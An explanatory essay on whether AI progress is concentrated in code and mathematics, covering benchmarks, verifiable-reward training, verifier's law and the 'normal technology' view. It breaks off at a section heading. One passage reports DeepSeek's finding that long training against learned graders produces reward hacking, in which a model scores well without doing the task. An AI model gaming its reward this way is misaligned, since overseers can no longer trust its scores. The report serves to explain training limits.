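# Are AI's Gains Concentrated in Code and Mathematics, and What Would That Mean for the Pace of Its Impact?

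## What is in dispute, and the terms needed to follow it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved faster at some kinds of work than at others, with the most striking recent gains in computer programming, mathematics and the search for security flaws in software. These are structured domains, meaning fields with explicit rules and plentiful recorded examples, where people can state exactly what counts as success. Researchers, economists and company executives disagree about how far this lead extends, what causes it, and whether it means AI will change the rest of the economy slowly or quickly.

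By late 2026 the lead was easy to see in mathematics. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. By his account, as reported in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps, some of which he did not yet fully understand. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every logical step. A day later the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of formal mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They certified only the proof, so the evidence for Claude's contribution is Alpöge's own account.

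Many lesser problems had already fallen. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* puts the number of long-standing open problems solved since September in the hundreds. Some of these results may not last. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, released 722 papers in October and by the middle of the month had withdrawn three and revised 14, according to Hindustan Times' *As AI cracks hard Math, how will my son's generation thrive?*

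Some companies say AI now writes most of their new code. Anthropic told investors, in the filing for its stock-market listing, that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Anthropic did not define a contribution, which might be one line or a whole set of changes, and no outside party has verified its internal records, as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the output, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), which adds that nobody has measured the share across the industry. Both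 companies sell AI, so they have more reason than most to use it heavily.

Most other occupations seem to have changed little. Lawyers, architects, salespeople and college professors use AI models, but according to the newsletter Understanding AI, there is little sign that the models are close to transforming those professions. The economist Luis Garicano, in DT Next's *Broken Doomsday*, notes that customer service in the United States lost 130,000 jobs in the year to May 2025, yet total employment in the 18 occupations most exposed to AI fell by only 0.2%. That year ended well before the strongest models of 2026 came out, so the 0.2% figure is weak evidence about their effects. He also cites a more recent national unemployment rate of 4.1%, half a percentage point higher than when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

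### Three questions

People who argue about this contrast often treat three separate questions as one: whether AI's gains are concentrated in code and mathematics, why they are if so, and how fast AI will change the rest of the economy.

People who agree that the gains are concentrated can still expect different futures because they disagree about the cause. If code and mathematics are easier to train for, their lead should last as long as other work stays hard to train for. If they lead only because AI companies have put most of their effort there, the lead could shrink once those companies turn to accounting or law. The pace of AI's impact also depends on what employers, regulators and customers do with the models.

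In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson compares two countries. The first teaches its students only mathematics and gives the best of them its most important jobs. It might do quite well, because people who learn mathematics easily tend to learn other hard things easily too. The second tries to live by selling mathematical advice, and would stay poor because the world buys little of it. Which country AI resembles depends on how much transfer there is, meaning improvement on kinds of tasks the model was not trained on. Hanson bets there will be little. Others think a system good enough at mathematics and code will learn the rest quickly.

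### How researchers measure the gains

Most claims about AI progress rest on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. It might contain programming problems, or office tasks such as finding likely data-entry errors in a spreadsheet of purchase orders. Once the best models score close to 100%, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, and researchers call it saturated. A high score is also less informative when the test is less realistic. Social scientists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what its designers intended.

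Because single benchmarks saturate, Epoch AI, a research institute, combines 41 of them into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out in an early form, resembles one from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the score to expect from a given model on a given benchmark is

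expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how sharply scores rise around that point. In Epoch AI's example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML, where the slope is 0.08, and 72% on ARC-AGI, where it is 0.21. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone, which is possible because many models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and only differences between models are meaningful. Epoch set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

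Epoch AI likens the index to an IQ test. Both give a single score, which cannot show where strengths lie, so a rising ECI could reflect broad gains or gains in only a few areas. Epoch therefore publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity on the same scale. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with an overall score of 160, and less well on other benchmarks.

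Some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for models, and *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives this as a reason to doubt that humans and AI models belong on a single scale. Researchers call the pattern jaggedness, meaning that a model may be expert at some tasks and poor at others that people find no harder.

A different measure, the time horizon, expresses task difficulty in human working time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, explains the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most of its tasks, it pays skilled professionals to do the work as quickly as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI agent (a model that uses tools and works through many steps) attempt each task six times. The agent usually succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to that decline.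 The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon, defined the same way, is shorter.

Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works on its own for two hours. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so an agent with that horizon does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

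The choice of tasks matters most for this dispute. METR draws them mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it picks self-contained tasks that a program can score. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire, without an experienced colleague's background knowledge, could do in two hours. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A long horizon on its standard suite is therefore mainly evidence about structured domains, and even there METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable.

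### How developers train a model

The usual explanations for the lead in code and mathematics start from how developers build a language model, a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be only part of a word). Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text that people have written. At each point, the training software compares the model's prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make that word more probable. The standard penalty for a prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct word, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. To lower this penalty across so much text, the model has to learn grammar, facts and a good deal of programming.

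Developers then use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The model makes many attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Human scorers are slow and expensive, but for some tasks a program can cheaply and reliably mark the result right or wrong by running code against tests or checking a proof in Lean. These are called verifiable tasks, and training on them is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

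An automatic checker such as Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but someone still has to confirm that the statement is the problem mathematicians care about. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities did this by comparing Alpöge's theorem with a version of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. Few professions have such an exact reference to compare their work against.

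The amount of training data may also explain why models do better in some fields than in others. Models write good essays, even though no program can grade an essay as reliably as Lean checks a proof. Hanson attributes that skill to the huge stock of human writing in the training data. Models might therefore do well in a field because it has many examples, because its results are easy to check, or for both reasons, as in programming.

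### From a better model to a changed economy

Economists call a technology general-purpose when most of the economy uses it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions. Electricity is the standard example. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor place AI in the same class and distinguish four stages between a discovery and its effects. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as language models. Innovation is the development of products that use those methods. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads, and it may require changes to organisations, customs and laws.

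A review of their work, published in the online legal scholarship journal Jotwell, gives an example from law. A new language model is an invention, and a better legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation. Diffusion comes when law firms take up the tool in large numbers. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example from programming that goes from language models to an AI code editor to individuals who use AI to make simple apps.

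Benchmarks and time horizons mostly measure invention. Any later stage can be a bottleneck, meaning a step that limits total output however much the other steps improve. Much of the disagreement among the three main views is about whether the later stages will hold AI back, and for how long.

The first view is that AI progresses fastest where its work is easy to check, so it will advance quickly where developers can build realistic practice tasks and slowly elsewhere. Understanding AI argues for this view and does not expect massive disruption to reach other professions in 2027 or 2028. The second, the normal-technology view, is that AI is a general-purpose technology whose large effects will unfold over decades and stay open to human control. Its best-known advocates are Narayanan and Kapoor. The third view is that progress is general, or soon will be, and that its effects will come within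 years. Its most prominent advocate is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) cites this forecast alongside Elon Musk's remark that in a benign future probably nobody will have a job.

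These views do not depend only on whether someone thinks AI's gains are concentrated. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument for slow effects would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, so they could accept that the gains are broad without changing their forecast. Someone who thinks the gains are narrow can still expect rapid change through AI research feedback, in which AI that is good at code helps build better AI, which then learns other work. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes an "alarmed" camp that expects broad gains and believes AI will soon be able to do the full range of white-collar tasks. The table sets out the four combinations.

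| | Effects spread slowly | Effects spread fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Gains concentrated** | AI excels at code and mathematics, learns other work slowly, and changes most occupations little for years (Understanding AI, Hanson) | AI that writes code speeds up AI research, and the better models that result soon take on other work (the feedback loop in Anthropic's filing, as Business Standard reports it, is the first step) |
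| **Gains broad** | AI could do most kinds of work, but firms, professions and laws take decades to adjust (compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor) | AI can soon do most white-collar tasks, and employers put it to use within years (Amodei; the "alarmed" camp, on what AI will be able to do) |

The top right cell requires the most steps. In its filing, Anthropic claimed that each version of Claude helps to build the next and that this continuously accelerates its own development. For this to bring rapid change to medicine or construction, the faster research would also have to produce models that are good at that work, and hospitals and builders would have to adopt them quickly.

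## The view that progress follows cheap checking

According to the first view, a model's progress depends on how much it can practise. It can practise millions of times on work that a program can easily check. For other work, developers have to use slower training methods.

Developers have only recently begun training models this way at large scale. In a review of 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) the "de facto new major stage" of training (quoted in Willison, 2025).

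### How a model learns from passes and failures

The Chinese company DeepSeek described its version of the training in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). This version uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each attempt against the model's other attempts at the same problem. If two of eight attempts pass the check, those two score above the group's average.

1. The checker gives each pass a reward of 1 and each failure a reward of 0. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25.
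2. The training software computes the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. For pass/fail rewards with mean p it equals √(p(1 − p)), which here is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433.
3. Each attempt receives an advantage, which is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. A pass gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73. A failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58.
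4. The software adjusts the model's parameters to make the two passing attempts more probable and the six failures less probable, in proportion to their advantages.

Each pass counts three times as much as each failure because passes were rarer. If six attempts had passed, each pass would have received +0.58 and each failure −1.73.

The method also limits how far one round of training can change the model. For each attempt, the software computes the ratio ρ of its new probability to its old one, and it tries to raise the average of

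min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where A is the advantage and "clip" holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, the software gains nothing by making a passing attempt more than 20% likelier in that round. A further penalty grows as the model drifts away from an earlier copy of itself.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first of the two models in the paper, was never shown a correct solution. It earned rewards only for correct final answers and for setting out its work in the required format. During training, its average score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training took 10,400 steps, each using 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. At five minutes per attempt, a person would have needed more than 200 working years to mark them all.

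The same model remained weak at writing and at open-ended questions, which DeepSeek attributed to the narrow focus of its training. The first view predicts this pattern, but the evidence comes from a single model from early 2025.

A model learns nothing in this way from a problem that it always solves or always fails. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that with pass/fail rewards, the size of the update scales with the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For eight attempts, the standard deviation is 0.33 with one pass and 0.43 with two, and it peaks at 0.50 with four, so the most useful problems are those the model solves about half the time.

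*DAPO* (2025), a refinement of the method, discards the problems that every attempt passes or fails and draws more until the batch is full of problems with mixed results. This can be expensive. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) works out how many attempts a model needs, on average, to produce at least one pass and one failure. If it succeeds with probability p, the answer is

1/(p(1 − p)) − 1.

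That is three attempts when p is 0.5, about 100 when p is 0.01 and about 1,000 when p is 0.001. A thousand attempts are practical if each is a short program that a computer can test in seconds, but not if each is a clinical trial.

As p approaches zero, the number of attempts needed grows without limit. A model therefore has to succeed occasionally before it can improve through practice, and most of that initial ability comes from the text developers first trained it on.

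### What tests and Lean contribute

A wrong reward can be worse than no reward. Without an answer key, developers can treat the model's most common answer as the correct one. *TRUER* (2026) gives an example in which 18 of 32 attempts share a wrong answer, 10 are right and 4 are wrong in other ways. The formula above gives each attempt with the most common answer an advantage of about +0.88 and each correct attempt about −1.13. Training then reinforces the shared error, so the wrong majority is likely to be larger in the next round.

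Random grading errors also harm training. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) derives how often a noisy judge gives an attempt an advantage with the wrong sign, so that training discourages good work or encourages bad. For a group of eight attempts and a judge whose errors vary as much as the attempts' true quality, the formula predicts the wrong sign about one time in seven for an attempt one standard deviation above or below average. Most attempts are closer to the average than that, and their error rate is higher.

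Programming has a remedy in unit tests, which are short programs that run a piece of code on a chosen input and compare the output with the correct one. A test of a sorting function might give it 3, 1, 2 and expect 1, 2, 3. Programmers already write such tests to protect their own work, and DeepSeek used sets of them to reward its model on problems from coding competitions. The tests run quickly and give the same result every time, but they cover only the cases someone thought to include, so a model can earn full marks for a program that fails on an input nobody tried. Keles, who writes about software verification, doubts that two people would write exactly the same tests for the same system.

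In mathematics, DeepSeek compared only the final answer with the key, so a faulty argument that reached the right number would also have received full marks. This method cannot grade proofs, because the result to be proved is known from the start. Lean removes both limits by checking the argument itself. According to Understanding AI, Lean in effect turns mathematical reasoning into a programming task, and a proof that passes is likely to satisfy mathematicians too.

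### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei generalises from cases like these, starting from the fact that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check. Other tasks are as hard to check as to do, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every claim in an essay may take longer than writing it. Proposing a new diet takes one sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

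Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability down into five conditions:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- many checks can run at the same time;
- the result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution;
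- the checker can rank solutions by quality.

He expects that within the next few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five. One example is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 smaller hexagons of a given size. Google's AlphaEvolve system works on problems of this kind by guessing, checking its guesses and improving on the best ones. The system does not need to learn anything useful for other problems, because people only want the answer to this one.

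Wei's claim is weaker than the word "law" suggests. His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that most of them are easy to verify. But he also notes that a hard-to-verify benchmark would be unlikely to become popular. The record therefore contains few hard-to-verify tasks on which AI could have failed, so it cannot establish that ease of checking made the difference. Ease of checking is also not enough to make a task solvable by AI. Anyone can confirm the prime factors of a very large number by multiplying them, but finding them is so hard that much of modern encryption relies on that difficulty. Checking a wrong guess does not reveal how close it was, so the task fails Wei's fifth condition, and a model that practised on it would fail every attempt and learn nothing.

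Karpathy (2025), in *Verifiability*, makes a similar claim about jobs. He argues that in the 1980s the best predictor of whether computers would take over a task was whether someone could specify the procedure exactly, as with typing or bookkeeping, and that the best predictor now is whether a model can practise the task. To practise, the model must be able to restart the task, attempt it many times, and receive an automatic reward for each attempt. If a model can't practise a task, its skill has to come from imitating people or from training on other tasks.

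The requirement that a task can be restarted excludes much work whose results are easy to score. A trial ends in a clear verdict, for example, but a lawyer cannot rerun it a thousand times with the same jury.

### The argument from robotics

Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, explained this obstacle in November 2026 with a concept from robotics called the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a robot's performance in simulation and its performance in the world. Figure, a robotics company, trained a simulated robot to walk and said it had gathered years' worth of demonstrations in a few hours. The trained model then worked on a real robot without further adjustment. Researchers who tried to teach a robot to hammer a nail by trial and error in simulation had much less success.

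The difference is in how the surroundings respond. A floor stays the same whatever the robot does, so it is easy to simulate. To simulate hammering, engineers have to model the forces and friction between the hammer and the hand, and if the model is slightly wrong, the robot can learn a technique that works only in the simulation. Ropes and half-full glasses of wine are even harder to simulate, and Lee thinks current methods are far from being able to simulate how people behave.

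Go has almost no gap between training and real play. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, became better than any human player by playing millions of games against itself, and the rules are the same against people. Programming languages also have exact rules, so code that works in a training environment should behave the same way elsewhere. The same goes for proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

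Lee thinks office work has such a gap, even though most of it takes place on computers, because almost every white-collar profession involves other people and the wider world. When robotics companies cannot simulate a task, they have to pay people to demonstrate it or put a mediocre robot to work and improve it on the job, and he thinks AI companies face similar difficulties. He grants that models are now much better at producing office documents from written instructions, but he still expects other professions to change slowly because of this gap.

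Lee argues that the kind of practice that worked for code requires a realistic environment as well as reliable automatic checking. A program can immediately record whether a salesperson closed a deal, but it cannot show how the customer would have responded to a different pitch. Essays have the opposite problem. A model can write them in training just as it would for a reader, but no program can grade them reliably.

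The comparison with robots has limits. Developers have an enormous written record of how people talk and argue, and they could train one language model by having it practise with another that plays the client. It is still unknown whether such a client would be more like the floor or the hammer, and we can't infer this from Lee's robotics examples. Many jobs also include long stretches of solitary work, such as legal research, which AI could change first.

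Software also has a sim-to-real gap. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy (2026) describes an AI agent that wrote the payment system for a small app he was building. The system credited purchases by matching the email address on the payment to the one on the user's Google account. The code was plausible, but customers often have two addresses, so some would have paid for credits they never received. The code would still have passed a test that gave each imaginary customer only one address.

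### Five explanations of the lead

Automatic checking and faithful simulation are two of at least five explanations for AI's faster progress in code and mathematics. The others are abundant recorded data, AI companies' choice of where to spend, and developers' familiarity with software. Code has all five advantages, so we cannot tell from its success alone which of them matter most. The explanations predict different results in other fields, and the table gives hypothetical examples.

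| Explanation of the lead | Where AI should improve quickly | Where AI should lag |
|---|---|---|
| Abundant recorded data | Fields with a large written record, such as translation, even if quality is hard to check | Fields whose experts write little down, such as skilled trades |
| Automatic checking | Fields with a computable right answer, such as payroll, even if written examples are few | Fields where experts disagree about quality, such as fiction |
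| Faithful simulation | Fields with fixed and known rules, such as board games | Fields that depend on how people react, such as sales, even if results are easy to score |
| AI companies' spending | Whichever fields the companies pay to train for next | Fields with few paying customers, even if checking is easy |
| Developers' familiarity | Fields close to developers' own work, such as data analysis | Fields in which AI companies employ few experts, such as nursing |

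Recorded data clearly matter, since a model needs some skill before it can practise. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of AI programming, traces much of that skill to sites such as GitHub, where programmers share code, and Stack Overflow, where they answer each other's questions. But data cannot explain the whole lead, because the AIME score of DeepSeek-R1-Zero rose fivefold during a stage of training that added no human solutions.

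That result is the best evidence here for automatic checking, because the model's score rose while its recorded examples stayed the same. It does not separate the effect of checking from that of simulation, because mathematics allows both. Sales or negotiation would be a better test. If models became expert negotiators by practising against crude imitations of people, scored only on the final deal, faithful simulation would matter less than Lee supposes.

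Karpathy now thinks verifiability is only part of the explanation. In his 2026 talk, he attributed the uneven abilities of AI models to whether a task is "verifiable" and whether "labs care" about it. For example, OpenAI's models improved greatly at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Karpathy credits the large amount of chess data that OpenAI added to the training set, though some people took the improvement as a sign of growing general ability. He also thinks AI companies have passed over many checkable tasks because skill at them would bring in little money. If he is right, some of the lead in code and mathematics reflects what customers will pay for. The effect of spending is hard to isolate, however, because companies have good reason to spend most where training already works best.

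Familiarity has the least evidence. The people who build AI models are mostly programmers, who can spot bad code quickly and know which programming tasks are worth practising. This plausibly helps, and if it does, AI companies could partly close the gap with other fields by hiring accountants or nurses. But familiarity does not seem to be enough. Karpathy complains that models still write bloated, repetitive code, a fault that developers must see every day. He says this is probably because training doesn't adequately reward elegance.

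### Building checks for other fields

Even if the account above of how models learn is right, progress in other fields may not be slow. As Wei points out, effort can make tasks easier to verify. Competition problems become trivial to check once somebody has written an answer key, and code becomes easier to check once somebody has written good tests. Developers can then use the key or the tests to train models as often as they like. An insurer might similarly train models on old claims whose correct outcomes it knows. Karpathy told his audience that "almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent", and suggested using a panel of language models to judge writing. *Writing-Zero* (2025) is one attempt to give writing a verifiable reward. If such methods work well and cheaply, other fields will lag only until someone builds the checks.

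DeepSeek's experience gives some reason for doubt. To make its DeepSeek-R1 model more helpful on general questions, the company trained a grader on 66,000 pairs of answers, with another of its models judging which answer in each pair was better. It found that long training against such graders leads to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task well. It therefore used general questions and these graders only in the last 400 of the final training stage's 1,700 steps, and used no learned graders for mathematics and code. Graders have probably improved since early 2025, so this is weak evidence about what they can do now.

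Much therefore depends on how long a model can train against an artificial check before its score stops reflecting the quality of its work. Developers could test this by building a check for a task such as contract review, training a model against it, and asking experienced lawyers to rate the model's work at intervals without knowing which version produced it. If the ratings kept rising with the score, and the gains held up on contracts for real clients, the case for slow progress outside code would be much weaker. If the score rose while the ratings stalled, Lee's forecast would be more plausible. Models might also improve at contract review without any such check, through transfer from code and mathematics, which would count against this view too.

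Even Amodei, who expects fast and general progress, has doubts about this kind of work. Wing's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, published by an investment firm, quotes a podcast on which he said he was 90% sure that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, but that his main long-term uncertainty was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Better graders might help with the novel, but they would help less with a Mars mission or Wei's diet, where the decisive result takes years.

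## The view that AI is a normal technology

Suppose developers built a reliable check for contract review, and a model trained against it became as good with contracts as the best models are with code. Lee would have much less reason to expect slow change in law, but Narayanan and Kapoor would still expect it, because their forecast is about what happens after a model becomes good at a task. The two Princeton University computer scientists made their case in *AI as Normal Technology*, the April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that gave this view its name.

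### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think this requires neither a technical breakthrough nor drastic laws. They call AI "normal" to reject the tendency, in both utopian and dystopian writing, to treat it as a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. By their definition a normal technology can still matter a great deal, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

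Proponents call AI a normal technology to describe today's AI, predict the foreseeable future and recommend how to treat the technology. The recommendation affects the prediction because they think the speed of change depends partly on what people allow. In a podcast interview quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025), Narayanan said that power is a property of an AI system and its environment together, and that people control the environment.

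Narayanan and Kapoor predict decades of gradual change as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. Their prediction covers a world with AI far more advanced than in 2025, and they make no claim about what comes after. They say that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world, but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

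Some readers took "normal" to mean dull or harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that powerful technologies from cars to social media have had effects nobody foresaw, and that AI companions had already taken most observers by surprise. They added that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but would not have shown that they were offering an alternative to the idea of superintelligence.

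### From a model to a product

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage between a new method and a changed economy has its own speed limit. The first limits how fast companies can turn a model into a product. A model may succeed at a task often enough to impress people but not often enough for them to depend on it. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the capability-reliability gap and consider it a major barrier to agents that book travel or deal with customers.

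The gap widens on longer tasks. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete a 30-step task without a mistake only about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). That may be good enough for a demonstration, but it is too unreliable for a travel agency to sell.

An AI system could become more reliable by learning from its mistakes, as AlphaZero did in a few hours of games against itself. But outside games, mistakes can injure people or cost them money. Developers of self-driving cars also improved them through repeated rounds of practice, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how much they could expand the driving in each round.

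This is close to Lee's argument about simulation. Better simulators would ease the problem, but they would help less where the knowledge does not exist yet. Finding out whether a drug works or what an economic policy does requires trying it on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably will not, and should not, let such experiments multiply quickly for the sake of AI.

Much useful knowledge is also unwritten and exists only inside organisations. An experienced insurance clerk, for instance, may know which garages inflate their repair bills. Models cannot learn this from public text, so they may have to learn it separately in each industry and, for complex work, in each organisation. Privacy slows this further, since hospitals and firms may be unwilling or legally unable to share their records with an AI company.

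Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of the reply that AI methods keep getting more general and so need less adapting. They picture computing as a ladder, with each rung reducing the programming that a new task requires. Machine learning let programmers supply examples instead of writing rules, and language models made a translation app almost trivial to build. In 2025, however, they saw no such trend in more complex products. The models that recommend posts on social media had become more general over the years, yet programmers still had to write the software around them, which could run to about a million lines.

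### From a product to everyday use

A company can release an AI model worldwide in a day, but users need time to change their routines and learn what the model gets wrong. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day.

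Use spreads even more slowly where errors do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier helped compile a list of about 50 ways institutions make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour or future, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these institutions still used simple, decades-old statistical methods. One reason is that complex models can fail in ways that tests do not reveal, as a tool for predicting sepsis did in hospitals. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration also require evidence of safety, which takes time to gather.

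That research looked at an older kind of AI, which an institution has to choose and install, but a doctor can start using a chatbot without waiting for the hospital to redesign anything. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which most American doctors reported using AI, but they note that the uses included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

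Reorganisation may take longest. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rebuilt their factories around them, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to require changes on a similar scale. In their 2025 guide, they wrote that individual habits tend to change slowly but predictably, while institutions may not reform at all. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century technology, despite the enormous cost of keeping it.

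They also argue that earlier technologies have already sped up many of the steps AI is good at, so speeding them up further may not help much. Regulations or other outside constraints are often what still slow the process. In competitive fields, people may also use the extra productivity against each other. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit file twice as many motions, the lawyers produce more work without bringing the dispute closer to an end.

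### What benchmarks leave out

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benchmarks measure progress in methods well but usefulness poorly. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the American bar exam, but the exam relies heavily on memorised knowledge, where language models are strong. It is a much weaker test of skill with clients or judgement about strategy. Benchmarks can easily test whether a model sorts legal requests into the right area of law. Automating legal filings would change the profession far more, but filings are hard for a benchmark to grade because good lawyers may disagree about how to argue a case.

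If Wei's verifier's law holds, benchmark scores will tend to rise fastest on the tasks that are least typical of professional work. Forecasts based on such tasks can have the same problem. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus defined "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave a 95% chance that AI would reach it by 2040, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this forecast is little evidence of whether AI will replace professional workers.

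"AI as Normal Technology", published in April 2025, favors building AI products and testing them with professionals in realistic conditions. It said that such studies usually found a modest benefit, mostly from helping people do their jobs rather than replacing them. The agents of 2026 are much stronger, so the size of the benefit may have changed.

### Specifying and supervising

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and keeping them under control. Factory work changed in a similar way, as people went from making things by hand to monitoring assembly lines, programming robots and checking quality. Specifying a task can take a lot of effort on its own, as it does when a company hires outside programmers.

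To supervise AI, they prefer methods from other kinds of engineering, such as regular audits, alarms for unusual behaviour, automatic shut-offs and strict limits on the information a system can reach. They do not think a person must approve every action, because that would lose most of the benefit and people would probably end up approving whatever the system proposed.

Narayanan and Kapoor developed this idea in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (AI as Normal Technology, June 2026), which describes software development as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". People decide what to build, write the program, then test it and take responsibility for it. AI has greatly reduced the work of writing the program. Narayanan and Kapoor think the outer layers will resist automation however good the models become, because they depend on understanding the business and on someone being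 accountable. They argue that if a firm can hand a decision to AI, its competitors can too, so that decision no longer gives the firm an advantage and people move on to harder ones.

How much this limits output depends on how much of the work the middle layer makes up. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a review of earlier research in which developers spent 9% to 61% of their time writing code. If AI reduced that time to zero and changed nothing else, developers at the low end could produce about 10% more, and those at the high end about 2.6 times as much.

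The outer layers may also be thinner in some fields than in others. The last layer can shrink where a program can do most of the verifying, as it did when Lean checked Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

A 2026 critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, uses chess to question whether people will remain useful in these partnerships. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov argued for years that a person and a computer together would beat the strongest computer alone. According to the critique, the person had stopped adding anything by about 2013.

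Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI surpasses people at chess, but they attribute this to the game rewarding fast calculation and think few other tasks resemble it. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The critic regards those predictions as already false or soon to be, and also cites protein structure prediction, where human accuracy had levelled off at about 40% and DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%, although a lack of speed was not the obstacle.

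The protein example is a good reason to doubt that human skill is close to the limit in most fields. It has less bearing on supervision, because biologists still choose which proteins to study and what to do with the results. Human supervisors would become unnecessary only if AI were also better than people at choosing aims and the public accepted that no person was answerable for the outcome.

### Which limits a better model would remove

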